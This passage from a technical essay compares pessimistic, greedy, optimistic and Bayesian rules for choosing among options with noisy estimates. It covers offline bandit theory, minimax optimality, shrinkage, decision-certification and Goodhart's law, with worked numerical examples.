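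A larger penalty can make a bound valid without improving the choice. Subtracting 0.995 from the line at every dose gives a valid lower bound, but the bound is still highest at a dose of 1, so the loss is still 1. To improve the choice, the penalty has to be larger at doses where the line is wrong, so the analyst must already have some idea where those are.

The analyst could instead restrict the options. With a maximum dose of 0.95, the line leads to a dose of 0.95, which has a true benefit of 0.96 and a loss of 0.04, but with a maximum of 0.995 the loss is 0.50. Bansak and colleagues tried this kind of restriction by pooling locations that had each received less than 1% of refugees. The algorithm could assign refugees to the pool but not to a particular location within it. The weighted estimate of the gain was then 17.7 points, with an interval from 4.2 to 31.1.

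Considering fewer answers helps only modestly when evaluators share errors. Afrin and Shihab's limit grows with √ln K, where K is the number of answers, so halving the square-root term requires cutting 10,000 answers to ten. With so few answers, the search may not find a good one.

In the revised loss bound, overestimation adds to the limit only at the chosen option, so a more direct approach is to let the search finish and then test that option. Six trials at a dose of 1, all with no benefit, would show with 95% confidence that its value is below 0.50, whereas the line predicted 0.995. The analyst must then choose again. Excluding only the failed dose isn't enough, because a dose of 0.999 would still rank near the top, with a true benefit of just 0.10. Each new test also adds to the chance of error, as with the repeated rounds of policy improvement described earlier.

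For answers from a language model, such a test needs an outside measure of quality. Random noise in that measure looks like an error shared by all the evaluators, so Afrin and Shihab use two outside measures whose errors are unrelated to each other or to the evaluators' errors. They applied the method to 80 pairs of answers to grade-school maths problems. The estimated variance of the evaluators' error was typically 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, so the guarantee was too weak to be useful. They calculate that a useful guarantee would require around 100,000 pairs.

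## Is the pessimistic choice optimal? Results from statistical theory

The limit of 2b(x*) holds for the pessimistic choice, but another rule might lose less. Rules are hard to compare because no rule can beat every other rule on every problem. For example, a rule that always takes arm 7 is unbeatable whenever arm 7 is the best.

Statisticians usually compare rules by their *worst case*, the largest average loss a rule has on any problem in a fixed class. The rule with the smallest worst case is *minimax optimal*, though theorists usually apply the term to any rule whose worst case is within a constant or logarithmic factor of the smallest possible. Which rule is optimal depends on the class, because adding a problem can raise one rule's worst case without affecting another's.

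*Instance optimality* is a stricter standard. It requires a rule to come within a constant factor of the best achievable loss on each problem, where "achievable" excludes rules like "always choose arm 7" that do terribly on other problems. A *weighted* worst case is a compromise between the two standards. We divide the loss on each problem by a measure of the problem's difficulty and compare rules by their largest ratio.

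### When the data must include the best arm

Rashidinejad and colleagues consider N observations, each from an arm picked at random. They measure coverage by C*, which is one divided by the best arm's share of the data. C* is 1 if all the data come from the best arm and 10 if a tenth of them do. Their class contains every bandit problem in which the best arm's share is at least 1/C*.

The best arm then has about N/C* observations. Putting this number into the Hoeffding penalty turns the limit 2b(x*) into

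√(2C* ln(2K/δ) / N)

Apart from the logarithm, the loss shrinks as √(C*/N), and the chooser doesn't need to know C* to get this guarantee. The number of observations of the best arm is random, but Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) show in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that it is almost always at least half the expected number. Allowing for this smaller number raises the limit on the loss by a factor of √2.

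If C* is 2 or more, no rule can improve on √(C*/N) by more than a constant factor. To see why, suppose that two arms each have a share 1/C* of the data and that their true values differ by about √(C*/N). The errors in their averages are typically about as large as this difference, so nobody can reliably tell which arm is better, and anyone who picks the wrong one loses about that much.

This argument breaks down when C* is below 2, because two arms can't both have more than half of the data. The chooser can then ignore the rewards and take the arm that appears most often. This fails only if the best arm happens to get no more than half of the observations, so with rewards between 0 and 1 the average loss is at most

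(2√(C* − 1) / C*)^N

If the best arm's share is two thirds, C* is 1.5 and this limit is 0.003 with 100 observations and below 10⁻²⁵ with 1,000. The pessimistic limit for two arms at 95% confidence is about 0.36 with 100 observations and 0.11 with 1,000.

Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that adjusting the penalty can't fix this. Suppose the penalty is L/√n. A very large L makes the pessimistic chooser take the most frequent arm. For the loss to be exponentially small when C* is 1.5, L has to grow like a power of N. But when C* is 6, an L that large makes the loss shrink more slowly than 1/√N. Always taking the most frequent arm doesn't work either, because when C* is above 2, a bad arm can have most of the data.

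I would not count this heavily against pessimism, because someone who already knows that most of the data come from the best arm can simply choose the arm with the most data.

### Several kinds of situation

Counting loses its advantage once the best action depends on the situation, as when a website has several kinds of visitor. C* is now the largest value, over all situations, of how often a situation will arise divided by how often it appears in the data together with its best action.

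Suppose C* is 1.1 and one kind of visitor will make up 5% of visits. The best action for these visitors needs to make up only 4.5% of the data. The best actions for all visitors together need to make up 91%, and the remaining 9% could all be records of one bad action for this kind of visitor. That action would then appear twice as often for them as the best one, even though C* is far below 2.

With S situations, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the pessimistic loss is at most

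√(S(C* − 1) / N) + S/N

Rashidinejad and colleagues show that no rule can guarantee a smaller loss, whatever the value of C*. Pessimism is therefore minimax optimal for every C* when there are at least two situations, up to logarithmic factors.

The S/N term comes from situations in which the best action never appears in the data. The other term contains C* − 1 instead of C* because, as Rashidinejad and colleagues explain, the chooser loses nothing in situations where the pessimistic choice is the best action. When nearly all the data come from best actions, few situations have enough data on a bad action for the pessimistic rule to choose it. With 100 situations and 10,000 records, the formula gives 0.01 for a C* of 1, 0.04 for 1.1 and 0.11 for 2.

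But the missing constants are large. The penalty in the proof is √(2000 ln(2SK/δ) / n), where K is the number of actions. With 100 situations, two actions and a δ of one in 10,000, an action needs about 30,000 records in a single situation before its penalty falls below 1. The theorem describes how fast the loss shrinks, but its penalty is too large to use in practice.

For sequences of decisions, Rashidinejad and colleagues left a gap between their guarantee and the best possible guarantee. Chen and colleagues report that methods which first estimate a model of how actions lead from one situation to the next now reach the best possible rate, even when data are scarce.

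### When any arm might be the best

Xiao and colleagues consider a different class of problems, in which each arm has a fixed number of observations and its true value can be anything between 0 and 1. The best arm may therefore be the one with the least data.

In this class, every rule's worst-case loss is at least a constant times 1/√n_min, where n_min is the number of observations of the least-observed arm. The greedy, pessimistic and optimistic rules all come within a logarithmic factor of this lower bound. This fits the three rules' limits derived earlier, which depend only on the penalties of x* and the chosen arm. If either could be any arm, all three limits can be as high as twice the largest penalty.

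An example from Chen and colleagues shows what this hides. One arm is worth 1 and has nearly all the observations, while the other is worth 0 and has a single observation. The noise in each observation follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The greedy chooser takes the worthless arm whenever its one observation comes out above about 1, which happens 16% of the time however much data the good arm has. We can also swap the two values, so that the good arm is the one with a single observation. With their penalties at 95% confidence and plenty of data on the well-known arm, the average losses are:

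| Rule | Best arm has nearly all the data | Best arm has one observation |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Greedy | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Optimistic | 0.99 | 0.00 |

The pessimistic and optimistic rules are mirror images. The greedy rule would be by far the best if we compared exact worst-case losses, since its loss is at most 0.17 for every pair of values. The three rules are equivalent under Xiao and colleagues' theorem because it ignores constant and logarithmic factors.

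### Why the two results agree

Rashidinejad and colleagues find pessimism optimal where greedy choice fails, while Xiao and colleagues find the two equally good. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) points out that these results don't contradict each other, because only Rashidinejad and colleagues hold C* fixed when they look for the worst case. Requiring C* to be small rules out the right-hand column of the table, where C* equals the total number of observations.

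The formulas agree too. The best arm has about N/C* observations, so √(C*/N) is one over the square root of that number. If any arm could be the best, the number could be as low as n_min, which gives Xiao and colleagues' rate.

So the case for pessimism depends on how the data were collected. Doctors who choose treatments for good reasons will produce more data on the better treatments, and a website that learns as it logs data will produce more on its better options. But if a company has ten years of sales figures for an old product and one week for a new one, the difference in the amount of data isn't evidence that either product is better.

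Xiao and colleagues give a reason to lean towards pessimism even without knowing where the data came from. Suppose that some arms have unlimited data and the rest have one observation each, and that every set of well-known arms of a given size is equally likely. The limit on the optimistic loss is then lower than the pessimistic one only if the well-known arms are exactly the worst ones. With ten arms, five of them well known, the chance of this is one in 252, but with two arms it is one in two. (This compares limits on the loss, and the losses themselves may differ.)

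Pessimism also does well compared with the policy that produced the data, and this result needs no assumption about the best arm. The pessimistic choice is worse than any arm x by at most 2b(x). Averaging this bound over the arms, weighted by their share of the data, limits how much worse the choice can be than the old policy. The average is small because arms with large penalties have little weight. With 10,000 observations of one arm and a single observation of another, Sentenac and colleagues' guarantee is about 0.01 for the pessimistic rule and 1 for the optimistic one, ignoring constants and logarithms.

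### No rule is near-optimal on every problem

Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule is instance-optimal when the data are fixed, so instance optimality can't be used to separate the rules. Their proof compares two problems that are mirror images of each other.

Suppose two arms have 100 observations each and a noise standard deviation of 1. In problem A, the first arm is better by 0.5, and in problem B, the second arm is better by 0.5. The greedy chooser picks the wrong arm about once in 4,900 times in both problems. A biased chooser takes the first arm unless the second arm's average is more than 0.2 higher. This chooser picks the wrong arm once in 2.7 million times in problem A, but once in 59 times in problem B.

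The biased rule is not absurd. Its worst-case loss over all possible gaps is about 0.10, compared with 0.024 for the greedy rule. This ratio of about four stays the same however much data we have, and both rules are minimax optimal by a standard that ignores constants. A rule biased the other way does equally well in problem B.

To be instance optimal, a single rule would have to do nearly as well as one biased rule in problem A and nearly as well as the other in problem B. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the greedy rule achieves the best trade-off between the two problems, but its loss in problem A is still about 550 times that of the biased rule. With 400 observations of each arm, and the bias reduced to 0.1 in line with the smaller errors, the ratio is about 70,000, and it grows without limit as the number of observations increases.

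Xiao and colleagues conclude that any rule that is optimal in one problem suffers "arbitrarily larger regret" in another. The ratio of the losses can be arbitrarily large because it divides a very small number by a much smaller one, but the losses themselves are tiny. In the example with 100 observations, the greedy chooser loses 0.0001 on average. The theorem is therefore a reason to give up on instance optimality as a standard here, but not to fear large losses.

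### Weighting problems by difficulty

Xiao and colleagues then propose a weighted worst case. They measure a problem's difficulty by how accurately someone could estimate the best arm's value if told which arm it is. A problem with plenty of data on the best arm counts as easy, and a rule that loses a lot on it scores badly.

By this standard, pessimism comes within a factor of about √(log n) of the best possible score, where n is the total number of observations, while the greedy and optimistic rules can be worse by an arbitrarily large factor. In the example from Chen and colleagues with 10,000 observations of the good arm, the average for that arm is typically off by 0.008. The greedy rule's loss of 0.16 is 20 times that error, and with a million observations it is 200 times the error.

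This result nearly restates the 2b(x*) limit, which already ties the pessimistic loss to the error at the best arm. Xiao and colleagues call it a characterisation of pessimism, which seems right. Someone who accepts these weights should be pessimistic, but the theorem gives no reason to accept them. Someone who cares about missing a good option with little data would want different weights.

### A good arm with three observations

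Suppose a mediocre arm has a mean of 0.3 and 10,000 observations, and a good arm has averaged 0.9 over just three. With Hoeffding penalties that cover both arms at 95% confidence, we get:

| Arm | Average | Penalty | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre | 0.30 | 0.015 | 0.285 | 0.315 |
| Good | 0.90 | 0.855 | 0.045 | 1 |

(The upper bound for the good arm would be 1.755, but no reward exceeds 1.) The pessimistic chooser takes the mediocre arm. If the good arm is really worth 0.9, the loss is 0.6.

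The guarantee holds but is of very little use, because the limit 2b(x*) is 1.71 and the loss can never exceed 1. Comparing with the mediocre arm instead gives a limit of 0.6 + 0.03 = 0.63, which means only that the chooser will do about as well as the mediocre arm or better. Such a comparison helps only if some arm whose value is known accurately is nearly as good as the best one, which is not the case here.

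The choice depends little on the exact confidence level. The chooser would pick the good arm only if it accepted at least a 43% chance of failure. More data would help quickly, though. If the good arm still averaged 0.9 after six observations, its lower bound would be 0.296 and the chooser would pick it.

Pessimism maximises the worst-case value, which is a different goal from minimising the worst-case *loss*. Here it selects the mediocre arm. If both intervals are correct, taking that arm could lose as much as 1 − 0.285 = 0.715, while taking the good arm could lose at most 0.315 − 0.045 = 0.27. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* illustrates the difference with a pair of arms and treats the choice between the two goals as a matter of preference. It also notes that randomising can lower the worst-case loss further. In this example, taking the good arm 73% of the time would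 limit the average loss to 0.20.

With two arms whose intervals extend equally far above and below their estimates, minimising the worst-case loss leads to the greedy choice. With more arms, it usually leads to the pessimistic choice. For every arm except the one with the highest upper bound, the worst-case loss is that upper bound minus the arm's own lower bound. Among these arms, the one with the highest lower bound therefore has the smallest worst-case loss. In the example with 101 arms, choosing the well-known arm could lose at most 0.52, while choosing any of the others could lose 1. The argument for pessimism is therefore stronger when there are a hundred poorly known arms than when there is only one.

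### When separate lower bounds are the wrong tool

Two papers from 2026 identify further problems that depend on what exactly the chooser is pessimistic about.

In sequential problems, some methods keep a set of plausible worlds, pick the one in which the best achievable value is lowest, and act as well as possible in that world. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) shows that this can lead to a bad choice. Suppose action x is worth 0.49 and action y is worth 0.51 in one world, while x is worth 1 and y is worth 0 in the other. The best achievable value is lower in the first world, so these methods choose y and risk losing 1 relative to the best action. Computing a lower bound for each action gives 0.49 for x and 0 for y, so the pessimistic choice is x, which risks losing only 0.02. The proof of the pessimistic guarantee needs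 a lower bound on the value of each option, not just on the best achievable value.

Even proper lower bounds can be the same for every option. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) studies how to pick a good answer from several that a language model has produced, using only a record of which past answers were good. In one of its examples, each question has two possible answers. The first is good on every question except possibly one, which is unknown, and on that question the second is good instead. On a new question, either answer could be bad, so both have a lower bound of zero and the pessimistic chooser has no basis for choosing between them.

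Yet the problem is easy, because the chooser can take the first answer unless the data have shown that it is bad. This fails only on the exceptional question, and if that question is common, it will soon appear in the data. The lower bounds don't reflect this because they give a rare exception as much weight as a normal case. Hanneke and colleagues' general solution is to learn which of two answers is better and then run a tournament among the candidates.

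They also give an example in which pessimism succeeds. The possible answers come in a fixed order, and all those up to some unknown cut-off are good. So if any candidate is good, the earliest one is. A chooser who uses this fact gives the earliest candidate a lower bound of 1 and all the others zero, and therefore picks a good answer whenever the candidates include one. If the chooser instead learns to score answers as good or bad only from past questions, the learned rule can't locate the cut-off for a new question.

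### When the chooser can gather more data

Optimism can be the better choice if the chooser will face the same arms again and can learn from each result. In the example with the mediocre arm, a pessimistic chooser takes that arm every time, learns nothing about the good one, and loses 0.6 per round, or 600 over a thousand rounds. An optimistic chooser starts with the good arm and stays with it.

An optimistic chooser would also lose fairly little if the three observations had been misleading. If the second arm were really worth 0.1, an optimistic chooser using the same penalties would give up on it after about 65 more tries and lose about 13 in total. But this loss grows with the number of poorly known arms. In the example with 101 arms, the optimistic chooser would need about 56 more tries of each poor arm to rule it out, so it would spend a thousand rounds trying only poor arms and lose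 250, while the pessimistic chooser would lose nothing.

Sentenac and colleagues therefore recommend pessimism for short runs and optimism for long ones. When new observations will far outnumber old ones, optimism has the better guarantee against both the best arm and the old policy. For a single choice from unevenly spread data, the two have similar worst cases against the best arm, but pessimism has the better guarantee against the old policy.

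They also designed a method, OTO, for moving from one to the other. The chooser keeps a budget for exploration, making the optimistic choice when the budget is positive and the pessimistic one otherwise. The budget counts every arm tried so far at its lower bound, so that a lucky result doesn't allow reckless exploration. Each pessimistic choice adds αβ to the budget, where β is the limit given earlier on how much worse the pessimistic choice can be than the old policy, and α controls how freely the chooser explores. If the number of rounds is known, the budget can also include in advance what pessimistic choices in the remaining rounds would add.

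In the example with the mediocre arm, with α = 1 and their penalties at δ = 0.05, this chooser tries the good arm immediately if there are at least seven rounds to play, and never tries it if there are fewer.

When the number of rounds is known, the method loses at most (1 + α)β per round relative to the old policy. Its total loss relative to the best arm is at most roughly the optimistic rule's bound plus 12K ln(K/δ)/(αβ). For the same two arms, this extra term is about 3,200, which exceeds the largest possible loss over 3,000 rounds, so the second guarantee is useful only in much longer runs.

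## Lower bounds compared with Bayesian averages

The pessimistic rule uses only the data about the options. Someone who also knows what such options are usually worth can combine that knowledge with the data and choose the option with the highest expected value. Smith and Winkler proposed this as the remedy for the optimizer's curse, and it is the strongest alternative to choosing by a lower bound.

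A Bayesian chooser starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution for an option's true value before seeing the data. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the estimate to give a *posterior*, the distribution after seeing the data. The chooser takes the option with the highest *posterior mean*, the average of its posterior distribution.

### How shrinkage works

Suppose the true values follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation τ, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with standard error s. Given an estimate f̂, the posterior probability of a true value f is proportional to

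exp(−½ × [(f − m)²/τ² + (f̂ − f)²/s²])

The part in square brackets is quadratic in f, so the posterior is another bell curve, and its mean is the f that makes the brackets smallest. Setting the derivative to zero gives (f − m)/τ² = (f̂ − f)/s², and therefore

posterior mean = m + α(f̂ − m), where α = τ²/(τ² + s²)

Taking a Bayesian average pulls every estimate towards the prior mean, so statisticians call it *shrinkage*. It moves a noisy estimate most of the way there and an accurate one hardly at all.

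Suppose restaurants' true averages centre on 4 with a standard deviation of 0.4, and single ratings have a standard deviation of 1. With five reviews, α is 0.44, so the perfect score of 5 shrinks to 4.44. With a thousand reviews, α is 0.99, so the 4.8 barely changes. The Bayesian diner therefore chooses the restaurant with a thousand reviews, as the pessimistic diner does, but would switch to the other once it had 25 perfect reviews. The pessimistic diner, using Hoeffding penalties, would switch only once it had 191.

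Shrinkage can also raise an estimate, whereas a lower bound can only reduce it. Shrinkage subtracts (1 − α)(f̂ − m), which depends on the estimate itself and is negative when the estimate is below m. A restaurant with five reviews averaging 3 would therefore rise to 3.56.

### Why the chosen option no longer disappoints

The posterior mean is the average true value of an option given the data. The data determine our choice, so the average true value of the chosen option, given the data, equals its posterior mean. This holds for every dataset, so the average disappointment is zero.

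Suppose three options have true values drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each estimate has a standard error of 1. The highest estimate averages 1.20, but that option's true value averages only 0.60. Here α is one half, so the option's posterior mean also averages 0.60. As with equal penalties, using posterior means doesn't change which option is chosen.

The blog post *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) raises a puzzle about this result. With a very wide prior, α is close to 1 and the Bayesian chooser does almost exactly what the greedy chooser does, yet only the greedy chooser is supposed to be disappointed. The puzzle goes away because the proof averages over true values drawn from the Bayesian chooser's own prior. If the true values are that spread out, the estimates rarely put the wrong option first, and neither chooser is disappointed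 much. If they are closer together than the prior implies, the Bayesian chooser is disappointed too.

### The price of a penalty

The Bayesian rule picks the option k with the highest posterior mean. Let j be the option that another rule picks from the same data. Given the data, the average of f(k) − f(j) is the posterior mean of k minus the posterior mean of j, which is never negative. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* uses this argument to show that the Bayesian rule beats the greedy one on average, but the same argument shows that it does at least as well on average as any other rule, including the pessimistic one.

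Suppose one option has a posterior mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.9, and another has a posterior mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Subtracting one standard deviation from each gives −0.2 and 0.4, so the lower-bound rule picks the second option and loses 0.1 in expected value. Any penalty above one seventh of a standard deviation leads to the same choice. For someone who trusts the prior and cares only about expected value, choosing the second option is a mistake.

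Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh (2023) argue in *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* that pessimism is a mistake even for someone who wants to avoid a large loss, meaning a large shortfall from the best option. They judge a choice by the loss that has only a small probability, such as 10%, of being exceeded, given the data. In a version of their example, one option is known to be worth 0.01, and ten others have independent posteriors, each with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone who subtracts two standard deviations from each mean takes the known option, and then has a 10% chance of losing more than 4.3, because one of the other ten will probably turn out to be very good. Taking one of those ten at random lowers this figure to about 3.0 and is worth 2 on average instead of 0.01.

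This is compatible with the limit of 2b(x*), which is weak when the best option is poorly known, as it almost certainly is here. In their simulations, Petrik and colleagues compared choosing the highest posterior mean with a published lower-bound method whose penalty grows with the number of features. With 50 features and a 10% error tolerance, that method subtracts 24 standard deviations, so it's no surprise that it did badly. But they also report that none of the penalty sizes they tried did better than no penalty. The simulated values came from the same prior that the methods used, which is the most favourable case for a Bayesian.

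Lower bounds suit a different goal, which is to get the highest value that a choice will reach with 90% probability. If the posteriors are normal, someone with this goal should maximise the posterior mean minus 1.28 standard deviations. In the example with posterior means of 0.7 and 0.6, this gives −0.45 for the first option and 0.34 for the second.

### When the prior is wrong

Suppose one option is known to be worth exactly 1. A hundred others have true values drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, and their estimates have standard errors of 1. The highest of the hundred estimates averages 2.80. With the right prior, α is 0.2 and the posterior mean of the option with the highest estimate averages 0.56, so the chooser nearly always keeps the known option.

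If the chooser instead believes that the standard deviation of the true values is 2, α is 0.8 and the posterior mean of the top option averages 2.24, so the chooser takes it. That option is still worth only 0.56 on average, so the wrong prior leads to an average loss of 0.44. A pessimistic chooser who wants all hundred lower bounds to hold together 95% of the time subtracts 3.28 from each estimate. The highest lower bound averages −0.48, so this chooser keeps the known option without using a prior.

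Could we learn the prior from the data? Readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a forum post that explains Smith and Winkler's method, asked where the prior should come from, and one described ten boxes of gold coins. The first contains exactly 50. Each of the other nine has a label showing its true count plus the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die. The labels are 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54.

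*Empirical Bayes* methods estimate the prior from the options themselves. The nine labels average 48.6 and have a variance of 71.5. The dice account for 66.5 of this, which leaves 5.0 for real differences between the boxes, so α is 0.07. The estimate for the box labelled 60 shrinks to 49.4, so the chooser takes the box with 50. This is the right choice because each of the others contains 45.

However, the chooser would have taken the box labelled 60 if the leftover variance had come out above 9.6 instead of 5.0. With nine boxes, chance alone often produces an error of that size. A pessimistic chooser subtracts 19, the most that the dice can add, and gets at most 41 for any of the nine boxes, so also takes the box with 50. This method doesn't depend on how much the boxes differ.

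More elaborate priors can reduce this sensitivity. The method in *Breaking the Winner’s Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) gives each experiment its own shrinkage factor on top of a shared one, so it can shrink some estimates much less than others. Such a model still requires an assumption about how those factors are distributed.

### What a guarantee is worth

In the example with 0.7 and 0.6, the pessimistic chooser gives up 0.1 in expected value but raises the value that the choice will exceed with 95% probability from −0.78 to 0.27. A hospital that has to keep its mortality below some limit might gladly accept that trade.

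A guarantee is also useful to someone who can't check the analysis. *Certified Decisions* (Andrews and Chen, 2025) considers a decision-maker who can either follow an analyst's recommendation or stay with a default of known value v. The analyst also reports a lower bound on the value of the recommended option, and this bound fails with probability at most δ. If values lie between 0 and 1 and the decision-maker accepts only when the bound is at least v, they can end up below v only if the bound fails, and then by at most v. The average value is therefore at least (1 − δ)v. With a default worth 0.60 and a δ of 5%, the average is at least 0.57, whatever prior or method the analyst used.

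If the outcome is money, the analyst could back the claim by selling insurance, for a premium of δ, that pays 1 whenever the bound fails. If the bounds are valid, the analyst wouldn't lose money on average.

Andrews and Chen work out the best rule for a decision-maker who weighs expected value under a prior against the worst case, and who expects recommendations to be better than their bounds. Under this rule, the decision-maker always accepts a recommendation whose bound is at least v, unless the worst case has so much weight that they never accept. If the bound is somewhat lower, they may accept only some of the time, with a probability that falls as the bound falls. They never accept if the bound is so low that they expect the recommendation to be worth less than v.

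### Aversion to uncertainty

A chooser may dislike uncertainty for its own sake. This differs from ordinary risk aversion, which Bayesian theory already covers by averaging the usefulness of money instead of the money itself. Someone who values a second million less than the first may prefer the option with a mean of 0.6 and still be maximising average usefulness.

In Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1989 theory of *maxmin expected utility*, the chooser has a set of priors instead of one, calculates an option's expected utility under each, and scores the option by the lowest result.

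Suppose an urn contains red and black balls in unknown proportions, and the chooser's priors put the chance of drawing red anywhere from 40% to 60%. A bet that pays 1 on red scores 0.4, and so does a bet on black. A bet on a fair coin scores 0.5, so the chooser prefers the coin to either colour. No single prior could lead to this preference, since red and black can't both have a chance below 50%.

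The theory weakens the *independence axiom* of expected utility, which says that if A is at least as good as B, then a lottery between A and C is at least as good as the same lottery between B and C, for any C. The urn example violates this. Bets on red and black are equally good, so the axiom implies that tossing a coin to choose between them is no better than betting on black. But the coin toss wins half the time whatever is in the urn, so it scores 0.5, while the bet on black scores 0.4.

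Under the independence axiom, a preference between two options doesn't change when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third option. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option is a fixed outcome that doesn't depend on the unknown facts. They add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, which requires that a mixture of two equally good options is never worse than either.

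The pessimistic choice fits this theory if the set of priors includes every prior that puts all its weight within the confidence set. The worst of these puts all its weight on the lowest value in the set, which is the option's lower bound. Chernozhukov and colleagues describe their rule in similar terms, as maximising worst-case welfare over a confidence set. But the theory permits a penalty without fixing its size, because it doesn't determine which priors belong in the set. Decision theorists disagree about whether such preferences are reasonable, and many regard the full independence axiom as a requirement of rationality.

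### Can correct beliefs defeat Goodhart's law?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its usefulness once people optimise it. Writers on AI safety forums have debated the closely related question of whether averaging over everything we are unsure about solves this problem.

Suppose a robot earns a point for each turn it spends on the correct one of two squares. It thinks the left square is correct with probability 50.1%, and it can't learn more. The robot maximises its expected score by staying on the left square forever. Switching back and forth would earn less on average, because the robot would waste turns moving between the squares, though staying may look like blind pursuit of a doubtful goal. The researcher Stuart Armstrong defends averaging over possible goals in cases that look like Goodhart problems.

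In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Armstrong accepts that averaging fails if it leaves out something important. For example, an AI whose goals mention only economic output and human survival won't protect happiness. But he argues that if we know all the variables and are unsure only which ones matter, averaging is better than a conservative rule that maximises the minimum over the possible goals.

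One of his reasons is that a minimum doesn't depend on how likely each possibility is. Suppose one of a plan's thousand features is essential, but nobody knows which, and removing any other feature would double the plan's value. Removing one at random nearly doubles the expected value. The conservative rule never removes a feature, because in one case out of a thousand the plan becomes worthless.

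Armstrong argues more generally that using a minimum needs some justification, and that we can build any such justification into the average. If we fear a particular disaster, we can estimate how bad it is and how much we would give up to avoid it. He says this argument is not fully proven. A commenter objected that it may fail against an opponent. If an enemy is placing landmines and can predict our route, any fixed probabilities we assign to the mines will lead us to a route that the enemy can mine. According to game theory, we should then prepare for the worst placement. This is a good reason for worst-case reasoning against an opponent, but it doesn't apply to ordinary measurement errors, because they don't respond to our plans.

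A more serious difficulty is that nobody has the ideal beliefs. In the *AISC team report*, a group at the 2023 AI Safety Camp agrees that maximising expected value is optimal with ideal beliefs, and also works through cases where the accuracy of each estimate is unknown. In a simple case of this kind, true values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Nine estimates in ten have a standard error of 0.1, the tenth has a standard error of 3, and we can't tell which is which.

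An estimate of 2 is probably one of the accurate ones, and its posterior mean is 1.67. An estimate of 6 is almost certainly one of the inaccurate ones, so its posterior mean is only 0.6. A Bayesian with correct beliefs therefore prefers the option with the estimate of 2. But a Bayesian who wrongly thinks that all the estimates have a standard error of 0.1 chooses the option with the estimate of 6, expecting 5.94 and getting 0.6 on average.

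The team's explanation is that a chooser with imperfect beliefs is still maximising a proxy, in this case an estimate of the ideal posterior mean. The search then favours options that those beliefs overrate, so the optimizer's curse applies to this estimate too. We could put a prior over our possible mistakes in choosing a prior, but that second prior may also be wrong, and the team doubts that further levels help. They suggest "soft" optimisation instead, such as choosing at random from the top-scoring options, but leave most of the testing to future work.

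A lower bound doesn't entirely avoid this regress, since its penalty also depends on assumptions. A pessimistic chooser with the same false belief about standard errors would subtract very little and also pick the estimate of 6. Pessimism's advantage is that some penalties, such as Hoeffding's, need only independent observations and a known range.

### When correcting the winner's estimate helps

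*Valuing Winners*, by Berman, Zhang and Zhao (May 2026), tests whether methods that correct the estimate for the winning treatment also lead to better decisions in randomised experiments. In the main simulations, each experiment splits 20 to 100 people equally between two treatments.

No correction kept the loss smaller than the greedy choice did, and some did worse because they hold back part of the data to test the winner. With 100 people and a gap of half a standard deviation between the treatments, the study's formula gives a 0.6% chance of picking the worse treatment when using all the data and a 3.9% chance when using half. With a gap of a fifth of a standard deviation, the chances are 16% and 24%.

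When the treatments were equal or fairly close, cross-fitting predicted the winner's value with the least bias. This method picks a winner on one half of the data and tests it on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. When the gap between treatments was large, the uncorrected estimate was best, because there was little bias to remove and correcting it only added variance.

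The study also simulated a commercial website-testing platform on which 82% of new versions make no difference. With 5,700 visitors divided among two to ten versions, the greedy choice again had the smallest loss. Empirical Bayes shrinkage predicted the winner's value most accurately when there were few versions, and corrections based on resampling the data did so when there were more.

The greedy choice did best under conditions that suit it. Every treatment had the same number of people, so the estimates were about equally accurate, and neither shrinkage nor penalties were likely to change their order much. With only two treatments, shrinking both estimates towards their joint average can never reverse their order, even if one estimate is much less accurate than the other. We therefore can't use these results to judge how the rules compare when some options have far more data than others.

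A correction can still change a decision when the winner has to beat something outside the experiment, such as the cost of adopting it. In the earlier example with three options, a winner with an estimate of 1.20 is worth 0.60 on average. If adopting it costs 0.80, a manager who believes the raw estimate will adopt it and lose 0.20 on average, while one who uses the posterior mean will reject it. But *Valuing Winners* warns that correcting the bias may also make the estimate so variable that a manager who insists on clear evidence of improvement rejects a treatment that is better.

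## Experiments with bandits, simulated environments and logged decisions

In the simulations at the end of the last section, every treatment had about the same amount of data and the greedy rule did best. When some options have far more data than others, pessimism often loses less, but how often it does so depends on how the researchers chose the problems.

### Simulated bandits

Xiao and colleagues also ran simulations to measure the losses of the pessimistic, greedy and optimistic rules directly. Their first problems had 100 arms with true values spread evenly from about 0 to 1, and single observations had a standard deviation of 1. One arm got 30% of the observations and the other 99 shared the rest equally. Pessimism did best whether the arm with 30% of the observations was the best or only the tenth best. Optimism did best when the best arm, or the ten best, instead got very few observations.

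We can calculate approximate average losses for problems of this kind, using their penalty of 3.9/√n for 95% confidence:

| Observations | Pessimistic | Greedy | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 of the best arm, 7 of each other arm | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 300 of the tenth-best arm, 7 of each other arm | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 1 of the best arm, 100 of each other arm | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

In the first two rows, the greedy and optimistic choosers take the same arm, because the 99 poorly known arms have equal penalties and the one with the luckiest estimate beats the well-known arm under both rules. In the last row, the pessimistic chooser passes over the best arm but loses little, because several other arms are worth almost as much. It would have lost much more if the best arm had been far ahead of the rest.

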